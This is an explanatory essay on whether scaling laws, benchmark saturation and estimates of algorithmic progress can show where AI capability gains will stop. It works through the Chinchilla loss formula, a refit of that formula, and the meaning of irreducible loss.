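# Whether scaling laws and emergent abilities show where AI capability gains will stop

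## What it would mean for AI progress to stop

Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate an AI model's performance to its size, its training data or the amount of computation used to train it. Emergent abilities are abilities that larger models have and smaller models lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. Both ideas come from work on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and people use both in arguments about how far AI will go. People who see a smooth scaling law tend to extrapolate it, but emergent abilities are a reason to distrust the extrapolation. Governments and companies care where gains will stop because AI may or may not reach the abilities that worry them most, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, before then.

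What evidence could show that AI gains will end by 2030, or before any system can break into a bank's network unaided? Claims about limits are common, and they appear to conflict. In *Stanford AI100 report*, Constantin (2026) wrote in November that Stanford's hundred-year study of AI finds scaling to be hitting limits. At about the same time METR, which evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at the developer Anthropic. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Both findings could be right, because "limits" might refer to the return on a bigger training run, and "progress" to scores that rise for other reasons.

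### The basic terms

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It consists largely of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model turns input into output. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, according to an article on AI hardware in the magazine Asterisk.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers build such a model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text. Its loss is the average error of those predictions, and the loss is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that came next. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, and it grows with both the number of parameters and the amount of text. In reasoning training, which comes later,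 the developer rewards the model for reaching correct answers through long chains of intermediate steps. This is easiest in fields like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses each time it works on a task, and using more of it on a hard problem often produces a better answer.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a model's task score is its measured success on a benchmark or on a set of practical tasks. A model's loss can improve slightly, meaning it gets better at predicting text, without the model fixing one more software bug. Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from inference compute, so "scaling is over" might be true only of pretraining.

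### Three curves

Only some curves have a stopping point. In a power law, the output is the input raised to a fixed exponent; the table uses the square root. An exponential grows by the same factor at every step. A logistic curve starts out almost like an exponential, then levels off towards a ceiling.

| Input or time, x | Power law, √x | Exponential, doubling each step | Logistic, ceiling of 100 |
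|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 4 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 256 | 72 |
| 16 | 4 | 32,768 | 99.7 |
| 25 | 5 | 16,777,216 | 99.999 |

In the power-law column, going from 1 to 2 takes three more units of x, going from 2 to 3 takes five, and going from 4 to 5 takes nine. Returns diminish, but the values have no upper limit, because any value can be reached by raising x to its square. Reaching 100 takes an x of 10,000, and reaching 1,000 takes an x of a million.

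In the scaling law that OpenAI found in 2020, loss falls as a power law as compute grows. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, as Asterisk reports. At that rate, halving the loss takes roughly a million times the compute, and halving it again takes another millionfold increase. Many versions of the formula add a constant, the irreducible loss, which the loss approaches but never goes below. Under this law, improvement doesn't end at any particular amount of compute, but each improvement costs more than the last, and whoever is paying may decide to stop. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of compute for a current frontier training run at about $500 million and for the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. They also mention that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were consistent with scaling laws.

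Only the logistic curve has a ceiling, and up to x = 4 its column is hard to distinguish from the exponential one. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Sigmoids behaving badly*. The logistic curve grows at the rate k(1 − y/L)y, where k is the initial growth rate and L the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the bracket is close to 1, so the rate is approximately ky and growth is nearly exponential. Early data therefore determine k but contain very little information about L. Sandberg and colleagues also construct a family of S-shaped curves that begin to slow only halfway to the ceiling. For these curves, even infinitely many perfect measurements below the halfway point fit every ceiling in the family equally well.

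### Four claims that share a word

The claim that AI progress will stop could mean that a measured curve has a ceiling, that an input will run out, that the method cannot learn something, or that progress will end before AI gains a specific dangerous ability. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

If successive models could draft contracts of 2, 4, 8, 14, 20 and 24 pages without a mistake, a logistic fit would give a ceiling of about 28 pages. The developer might still have all the compute and text it wanted, and the method might manage longer contracts if anyone collected examples of them. The limit on contracts also would not show whether the same models could write malicious software. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fit a similar S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons (the length of task, in skilled-human working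 time, that a model completes half the time) and find that growth has already passed the point where it starts to slow. They present this as a sign that exponential forecasts are fragile, and say that they are not offering a rigorous forecast themselves. In an older example, which Bengio and colleagues take from the OECD, the cruising speeds of passenger aircraft climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because of practical limitations, although military jets flew faster.

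If no electricity grid connected another large data centre from 2030, and the largest training run stayed at 10²⁹ FLOP, capability gains could still continue, because better algorithms get more performance from the same compute. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold per year, with a possible range of twofold to sixfold. At the threefold rate, five years of better algorithms would be equivalent to using about 240 times as much compute. Experts disagree about whether algorithms would keep improving that fast. The freeze would also not show what the method is unable to learn, and a dangerous ability might arrive before or during it.

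A limit on the method would look different. Suppose someone proved that a model whose parameters stay fixed after training can never learn an employer's unwritten habits over months of work. The proof could hold while compute doubled every year and every published benchmark score rose, as long as no benchmark lasted for months. A criminal using the model to look for a flaw in a program would not need the missing ability. Developers could also change the method, and the proof, though still correct, would not apply to the new one.

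The claim about danger is the narrowest. Suppose a forecaster says that AI will never guide an untrained person through every step of making a dangerous virus, because developers keep the relevant papers out of the training data and laboratory workers never write down much of what they know. The forecaster could be right even if scores on biology exams kept rising, compute was plentiful, and the training method could learn the steps if given the data. The reverse case, in which gains stop but the danger remains, matters more for safety. A plateau, meaning a lasting end to gains in an underlying capability, protects against a dangerous ability only if it comes before AI reaches that ability. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help towards biological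 weapons. The companies would still have had that problem if all gains had ended that December.

The claims also differ in how long a stop would last. In an OECD scenario reproduced by Bengio and colleagues, progress has stalled by 2030. The possible causes include diminishing returns, a shortage of compute, a fall in investment and a lack of algorithmic breakthroughs. Investment can recover within a year or two, but a limit on what a method can learn lasts until someone replaces the method.

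### When the test is what runs out

A model that answers all 100 questions on a test correctly cannot score any higher, whatever it learns afterwards. This limit, called saturation, is a property of the test. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a test as saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest that the test allows in practice. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls this stagnation, which may come from the models, noise or faults in the test.

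Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the gap's standard error. The index equals 1 when the two scores are level and falls towards 0 as they spread out. On a test of 400 questions, scores of 95% and 93% give an index of about 0.93. (The standard error treats the 400 questions as if there were only 20, so that very large tests do not dominate the comparison.) Scores of 52% and 50% on the same test give a higher index, about 0.98, even though the models get half of the questions wrong. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, and they acknowledge that a high index can occur at low scores. They find that 29 of 60 benchmarks have an index of 0.7 or more. Those benchmarks do not clearly separate the leading models, but the models have not necessarily mastered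 them or reached a limit in the abilities they test.

Scores can also level off because of mistakes in the test. Akhtar and colleagues cite SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions.

The researcher David Manheim argues more generally that a metric can reach its limit while progress continues toward the goal it stands for. Tests have a maximum score, but developers and their customers want more useful systems. His example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip at a given price doubles about every two years. Manheim holds that growth in transistor density, which buyers had never wanted for its own sake, broke down in the 2010s, while energy use per computation and cost per transistor continued to improve.

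Part of this example is backwards. According to Asterisk, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, while the number of transistors per chip kept growing. PC Gamer's *Google says per-transistor chip costs stopped getting cheaper 10 years ago* reports the same claim about cost from Google's Milind Shah. The argument still holds, because one measure that people had tracked for decades hit a limit while the speed of the graphics chips that train AI models still doubled roughly every two years. Kressel, writing on electronics for the OECD, similarly argues that an established line of innovation eventually reaches diminishing returns, and that an unexpected innovation elsewhere can then speed progress up again.

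Manheim's argument shows that AI may still improve when a score can't rise, but it gives no reason to expect that improvement. He expects it because developers have commercial incentives and have already found ways around obstacles, and because it would be surprisingly convenient if a limit on AI fell just below human intelligence. Those are judgements about what is likely, and one can accept his point about metrics without sharing them. A metric can also improve faster than the goal it stands for, as METR's is doing if Naam is right. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI's ability to do long, messy research tasks is growing much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

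### What a forecast of a stop has to state

A useful forecast names a quantity, the level at which it will stop, a date, and the conditions under which the forecast holds. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* provides most of these for one input, training data. It estimates that developers will have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens available for training by 2030, and it warns that text generated by AI models could raise the total substantially. That much data would be enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a range in which the higher figure is more than 3,000 times the lower one. Using this forecast to draw a conclusion about cyberattacks would also require linking compute to loss, loss to task scores, and task scores to what an attacker can actually do.

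The level is usually the hardest part. Bengio and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot reliably predict where diminishing returns on the main inputs will constrain progress. A date at least makes a wrong forecast easy to spot. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that oil production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. Sandberg and colleagues describe a steady stream of later papers that announced an imminent world peak while production kept rising. Anyone could see that those forecasts had failed because they gave a quantity and a year. The claim that "scaling is hitting a wall" gives neither, so it cannot be shown to be wrong in the same way.

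A testable forecast that AI progress will stop might be that no model released before 2032 will succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person more than 200 hours, provided that at least one developer keeps spending $1 billion or more on its largest training run. The forecast would be wrong if that spending continued and a model reached 300 hours in 2030. If the spending stopped, the forecast would no longer apply, and we wouldn't learn whether it was right.

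## The claim that recent progress is ordinary methods scaled up

The scaling explanation is the claim that recent AI progress comes mainly from giving known methods more compute and data. In its weak form, the claim is that compute and data account for most of the gains so far. In its strong form, it is that developers will need no fundamentally new ideas for future gains. Someone can accept the weak form and reject the strong one, because scaling may not be enough to produce the next gains even if it produced most of the past ones.

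### Where the idea comes from

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues from seventy years of AI research that researchers should prefer methods that keep improving as compute grows. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, then lost to programs that relied on general methods and cheaper computation. This doesn't imply that today's methods will be enough. The Indian Express' *Making models bigger won’t get us far, AI must adapt like humans* (2026) counts Sutton among the researchers who argue that the scaling laws are broken.

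Three years before Sutton's essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered something closer to the strong form. In *Prosaic AI alignment* (2016), he asked what would follow if developers built human-level AI with techniques like those of the day, without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He treated this as a possibility rather than a forecast, and thought it deserved work because, if it came true, safety researchers could already study systems of the relevant kind.

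After OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, the writer Gwern Branwen predicted in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that neural networks would generalise better and show new abilities as they absorbed more data and compute. GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2, and Branwen was surprised that the increase did not bring diminishing returns. Two years later, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he recalled that many readers had dismissed GPT-3 as a waste of money because its benchmark scores rose only moderately, and he judged that his hypothesis had held up. The success of one very large increase in scale is good evidence against the people who expected it to fail, but weaker evidence about later increases.

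### Two arguments from one premise

People use the scaling explanation to argue for opposite conclusions. The exhaustion argument runs:

1. Recent gains came from scaling up compute and data.
2. Compute and data cannot keep growing as they have.
3. So the gains will end.

The continuation argument starts from the same place:

1. Recent gains came from scaling up compute and data.
2. Current methods lack nothing essential.
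3. So the gains will last as long as compute and data grow.

The exhaustion argument also requires that nothing else will produce gains once scaling slows, but better algorithms could. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so that effective compute, the product of the two, grows twelvefold. Training compute then contributes more than half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If it stopped growing, progress would slow a lot but not end.

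The continuation argument depends on an unstated assumption that the past relation between inputs and abilities will hold at scales nobody has tried. A method might be able to learn everything in principle and still need a thousand times more compute for each further step. The claim that nothing is missing from current methods also needs its own support, because past gains from scale show only that those methods were enough for the abilities they reached.

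### The case that scaling is running out

Stanford's AI100 report of November 2026, *AI Goes Mainstream*, states both premises of the exhaustion argument. According to Smith's (2026) summary, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, scaling drove the main advances in generative AI over the last five years but is now running into data and compute constraints. Constantin reports that the 12-person panel, chaired by the Oxford professor Michael Wooldridge, considers new high-quality data scarce and the compute for frontier models too expensive.

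Constantin reports that the panel expects further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer. According to Smith's summary, the panel adds that if the current pace continues, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five. The panel therefore predicts a change in where gains come from and does not conclude that they will end, so citing it as evidence of a coming plateau requires a further premise.

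The *2026 AI Index Report*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, finds that AI capability is accelerating rather than levelling off. One of its examples is a rise in scores on SWE-bench Verified from 60% to near 100% in a year. This example is weak support because OpenAI found faulty checks in many of the benchmark's tasks, but the report also finds that models match or exceed human baselines on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics.

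Sara Hooker, a member of the AI100 panel who runs Adaption Labs, makes a more specific case against size in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*. She argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing rapidly. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hooker also plotted two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and found a systematic trend of smaller models outperforming larger ones. She told The Indian Express that "just making the model bigger is done", though she still expects good returns from reasoning training and inference compute.

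Her comparisons of newer small models with older large ones show that developers learned to build better models, but a large model built the new way might be better still. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tests the effect of compute more directly. It uses scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one capability scale, then looks at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation contains four models of different sizes that share the same algorithms and data. Within each generation, capability rises with training compute, and ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units on average. For comparison, the best models as a group gained about 0.55 units a year from all causes, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The newest of these Llama models came out in 2024, so the result can't show what another tenfold increase would add today.

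Training compute can also grow while model size does not. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that reported parameter counts have stayed near 1 trillion for three years while training compute has continued to rise, although the leading developers no longer report their parameter counts. Developers can use the extra compute to train a model of the same size on more text. Llama-3 8B took about 20 times as much training compute as the first Llama model of roughly its size. This evidence supports Hooker's claim that bigger models are no longer the main route to gains better than it supports her claim that scaling is over. In the same interview, she said that pretraining may still bring some gains, and that her disagreement with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was about whether anyone would make a model four times larger next year.

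The uncertainty she points to matters for regulation. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asks whether reaching a given amount of compute changes a model's risks at all. If an 8-billion-parameter model can outperform one with 180 billion, a rule based on size will miss some capable models.

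The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed the continuation argument in 2024. They pointed out that scaling laws describe loss, while users care about new abilities, and no comparable law predicts which abilities the next increase in scale will bring. According to Dubach, Hooker makes the same point. If models can do little beyond the tasks represented in their training data, more data will stop helping once it covers all the tasks it ever will. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that a trend can end without any sign in the trend line. For example, chip makers stopped raising processor clock speeds in the 2000s because higher speeds had become too expensive and no longer improved overall performance by much.

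If the trend line contains no warning of its end, that is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of a stop as well as confident forecasts of continued gains. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this, and wrote that there might be a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left or none. They firmly concluded only that scaling *alone* would almost certainly not lead to artificial general intelligence, which leaves room for gains from other sources. Later that year, in *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Ströbl (2024) called it premature to declare model scaling dead.

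### How much came from compute

Both arguments assume that scale produced the gains. Researchers test this by estimating how many times more compute an old method would have needed to match a new one, and they attribute that factor to algorithmic progress.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The estimate is based on results for 231 models, published between 2012 and 2023, on standard collections of text. The paper fits to these results a scaling law in which loss falls as a model gets more parameters, N, and more training tokens, D. It replaces N and D with effective values that grow every year even when the real ones stay fixed. For parameters, the effective value is N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)), where Y is the year,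 Y₀ a reference year and a the rate of progress.

At that rate, better algorithms from 2014 to 2023 were worth about a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Training compute itself grew about a millionfold over the same years, so measured in powers of ten, it contributed a little under two-thirds of the combined gain. In a separate calculation, which averages what each factor adds when combined with the others, compute scaling accounts for 60–95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5–40%.

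This supports the weak form of the scaling explanation, but only for loss in pretraining up to 2023. The data do not directly show a 22,000-fold saving. New algorithms and bigger training runs also tended to arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate.

The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues uses benchmark scores instead of loss, so it can also capture improvements made after pretraining. It models capability as C = k log F + b, where F is training compute, k is the capability gained per unit increase in log F, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The average k across Llama generations is 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Together, these figures imply that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold, each year. The estimate ranges from no reduction to 50-fold, depending on which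 Llama generation is used to calculate k. Tracking the models with the best algorithms, rather than the most capable models, gives a ninefold reduction a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

On these figures, if training compute stopped growing, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year, more than half the current rate of 0.55. This is much less favourable to the exhaustion argument than the 2024 estimates are. But the range is 0.1 to 0.5 units, so the rate could be anywhere from less than a fifth to about nine-tenths of the current one. The calculation also assumes that an algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, and the paper says it has too little data to test this in detail.

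### Algorithms that work better at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained small language models with and without well-known improvements and measured how much compute each improvement saved. Most saved less than half. All the changes they tested, from the LSTM (a common design before 2017) to a modern transformer (the design behind today's language models), together made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap. Even after adding other studies' estimates for improvements they did not test, the total stayed below 100 times, far short of 22,000.

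Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, and they extrapolated it to about 350 times for a typical 2023 training run.

A second improvement that depends on scale is a better division of compute between parameters and training text. In 2020, OpenAI's researchers advised spending most additional compute on parameters, but in 2022 a team at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction made training 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 scale. Including smaller improvements, they estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that gain in logarithmic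 terms.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain from algorithms | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 paper | Loss, 2012–2023 | About 2.8 times a year | 1.8 to 5.3 times a year |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 paper | Benchmark capability, most capable models | About 6 times a year | 1 to 50 times a year |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023-sized runs | Loss, 2012–2023 | About 2.1 times a year, 3,360 times in total | No single range; depends on the extrapolation |
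| Gundlach and colleagues, runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP | Loss | About 20 times in total | No range given |

The last row suggests that someone with a very small budget gained less from a decade of better algorithms than from better chips. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain from chips at about 32 times. The 2023 figure depends on a long extrapolation, because their largest model had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. They acknowledge that more careful tuning might improve the LSTM's results. When they made the difference between the two designs' scaling exponents 25% larger or smaller, the scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total.

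Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with invented numbers. Suppose that mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model's parameters for each token, is equivalent to 1.1 times more compute than an ordinary (dense) model in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, and 4 times more in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Moving from the smaller dense model to the larger mixture-of-experts model is then equivalent to 400,000 times more compute. The developer ends up with the same model whichever change it makes first, but the order affects how much of the gain is attributed to each. If it scales up first, scale accounts for 100,000 times and the new design for 4. If it changes the design first, the design accounts for 1.1 times and scale for about 364,000.

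There is therefore no single way to divide progress between scale and ideas when an idea is worth more at larger scale. The 2024 paper averages over the possible orders, which produces a number but doesn't show what would happen if scaling or new ideas stopped. Gundlach and colleagues give a more extreme example, a series of mixture-of-experts models that differ only in how much compute developers spend on them. The models' algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, although nobody has invented anything, and don't improve at all when compared with a dense transformer.

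Better data causes a similar problem. The 2024 paper cannot separate gains due to better text from gains due to algorithms that make better use of the same text. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study with a claimed tenfold efficiency gain from one carefully filtered dataset, though most of the older web datasets in that study were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency. Filtering leaves a developer with less text, so the gain is hard to describe as "more data", but filtering is hardly a new idea about intelligence either.

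We can still ask what would happen if compute stopped growing and research continued. Larger training runs would no longer make existing algorithms more valuable, and Gundlach and colleagues add that researchers might miss new algorithms whose benefits appear only at scales they can't test. The estimate of 0.3 capability units a year is then probably too high, because it comes from years when compute was growing quickly.

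Davidson thinks the correction is small, because AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months. In his example, which uses a longer gap, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, which suggests an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times. If the company tested its 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale, the gain might be 2.5 times. Progress would then be slower, but far from stopping. These numbers are invented too, and Davidson is guessing at how companies measure their progress, so he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

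The same experiments also count against the strong form of the scaling explanation. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gain in efficiency, measured on a log scale, to the change from LSTMs to transformers, and suggest that future progress may also depend more on new designs than on refinements. If their extrapolation is right, a transformer could match an LSTM trained on a typical 2023 budget with about 1/350 of the compute.

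## Scaling laws for prediction error and the floor they contain

Most of the evidence so far about what scale contributes comes from curves fitted to loss. Many of these curves level off at a floor, called the irreducible loss, but this floor does not necessarily mark the point where AI gains will stop.

### From learning curves to a formula

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) traces scaling laws back to 1994, when Cortes and co-authors fitted a power law plus a constant to a neural network's errors as its training data grew. Hestness and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, showed that this pattern holds over many orders of magnitude of data. They divide a learning curve into regions. In the power-law region, each new example helps the model predict examples it has not seen. In the irreducible error region, more examples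 no longer help, for instance because some of the labels are wrong. None of the real applications they studied had reached the irreducible region, but they confirmed a lower bound on error in toy problems.

*Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) turned these curves into forecasts of how much data a field would need to reach a target error. The targets came from experts and from earlier studies that estimated the lowest possible error. The curves had not yet begun to flatten, so they couldn't be used to estimate that minimum. Language needed the most data because its errors fell most slowly.

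Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted power laws to the loss of language models as parameters, training text and compute grew. Some of the trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude, and the width and depth of the network mattered little. They advised training very large models on a modest amount of text and stopping well before the loss had finished falling. A developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text.

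Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) disagreed with Kaplan and colleagues in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At DeepMind, they trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion. They attribute part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers lower it during training, and Kaplan and colleagues used one fixed schedule for every model. Partway through such a run, the learning rate has not yet come down, so the measured loss is too high. This made training on less text look less effective than it was. Many of Kaplan and colleagues' models were also small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

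To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. This took the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on less than a quarter as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including by more than 7 points on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions. Chinchilla's compute budget was almost 200 times the largest of the nine budgets used in one of their analyses, so the advice about how to divide compute worked with far more compute than the runs it was based on.

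### The formula, term by term

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) credits the form to a 2019 paper by Rosenfeld and co-authors. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the error that even an ideal predictor of the same text would make, because the earlier words never fully determine the next one. A/N^α is a penalty for limited size, since even the best transformer with N parameters is worse than the ideal predictor. B/D^β is a penalty for limited training, since the developer has only D tokens and normally uses each once, which leaves the model short of the best that its size allows.

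A and B set how large the penalties are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the size penalty by 21%, and doubling the text cuts the training penalty by 18%.

For Chinchilla, the size penalty is 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34, or 0.083, and the training penalty is 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28, or 0.163. Adding E gives a loss of 1.94. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. If a developer increases N and D by the same factor, that factor is about 3.2 for ten times the compute and 10 for a hundred times.

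| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Training penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 1.69 |

Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each correct token. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, a loss of 1.81 to 16%, and the floor to 18%.

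Reducing one penalty doesn't reduce the other. If the developer kept Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens and added parameters without limit, the training penalty of 0.163 would remain, and the loss would never fall below 1.85. A hundred times the compute, split evenly between parameters and tokens, would bring the loss below that level. A shortage of text could therefore keep the loss well above E.

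The exponents can also change. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that theory gives exponents of ½ for simpler cases, and say that future methods should aim for higher exponents. If both exponents were ½, a hundred times the compute would cut the penalties to about a third, whereas with the published exponents it only halves them.

### An error in the published floor

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered the data from a chart in DeepMind's paper that showed each model's size and compute by a dot's position and its loss by the dot's colour. They then fitted the same formula to 240 of the models and got an E of 1.8172, with a standard error of 0.03. DeepMind's unrounded value was 1.6934, about four standard errors lower.

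The main cause was that DeepMind's fitting procedure stopped before it had found the best values, which one of the lead authors later confirmed. Stopping early also produced uncertainty ranges so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the training penalty by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

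With the refitted constants, the formula gives a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla, 1.92 with ten times the compute and 1.89 with a hundred times. The published constants gave 1.81 with a hundred times the compute, slightly below the new floor of 1.82. Refitting cut the estimated room for improvement, Chinchilla's distance from the floor, by about a third, from 0.25 to 0.16.

The refit supports the advice to grow parameters and text together. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best ratio of tokens to parameters, which changes with compute C as C^((α − β)/(α + β)) and so stays constant only if the exponents α and β are equal. For every hundredfold increase in compute, the best ratio grows by more than half with the published exponents but falls by about a tenth with the refitted ones. The refitted ratio stays near the 20 tokens per parameter that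 DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

The floor is much harder to estimate than the ratio because it is the loss at unlimited model size and unlimited data, which is further from any real training run than the formula's other predictions. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula describes DeepMind's runs well when fitted to all of them, but that even its predictions for larger runs left out of the fit get worse as the gap in compute widens.

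### What a model at the floor could do

Hoffmann and colleagues write that E should correspond to the entropy of natural text, meaning the uncertainty that would remain for a perfect predictor. Fitting the formula can't confirm this, because fitting any formula with a constant term produces a value for that constant. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) acknowledges the problem by listing an irreducible error among the conditions its formula must satisfy and by presenting the formula as a good approximation rather than the true relationship.

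E also depends on the text being predicted. Program code is more repetitive than fiction, so a model trained and tested on code should have a lower floor. E seems to depend on the type of model too. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same formula to diffusion language models, which learn to restore corrupted text, and finds a higher irreducible loss than for models that write from left to right. This suggests that E measures more than the unpredictability of text, though some of the gap may come from scoring, since researchers usually report an upper bound on a diffusion model's loss.

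The bigger problem with reading E as a limit on ability is that loss is an average over all tokens, most of which are easy or unimportant. Suppose one token in 10,000 settles a hard problem, such as the first digit of the answer after a long calculation. An older model gives the correct token a probability of 1%, and a newer model gives it 90%. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.1, but the average over the whole text falls by only 0.00045. Ten times Chinchilla's compute lowers the average by about 0.07, which is 160 times as much. A model could go from almost always failing at these problems to almost always solving them, and the average loss would change by far less than the uncertainty in E.

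So a loss close to E doesn't mean that a model has little left to learn. E also doesn't correspond to the ability of the people who wrote the text. For example, a chemistry paper may describe a reaction and then report its yield. The chemist found the yield by running the reaction, but a model could lower its loss by predicting the yield from the description, which perhaps no chemist can do. E doesn't directly limit reasoning training, because that training rewards correct answers rather than text prediction.

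But E doesn't support the idea that ability is unlimited. A model could come within 0.0005 of the floor and still fail on every token that determines whether it solves a hard problem. The text may also lack the information a task requires, in which case even the ideal predictor wouldn't learn to do it. And the formula doesn't guarantee that anyone can get close to the floor, since each further step towards it takes more compute and data than the last.

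### The scaling paradox

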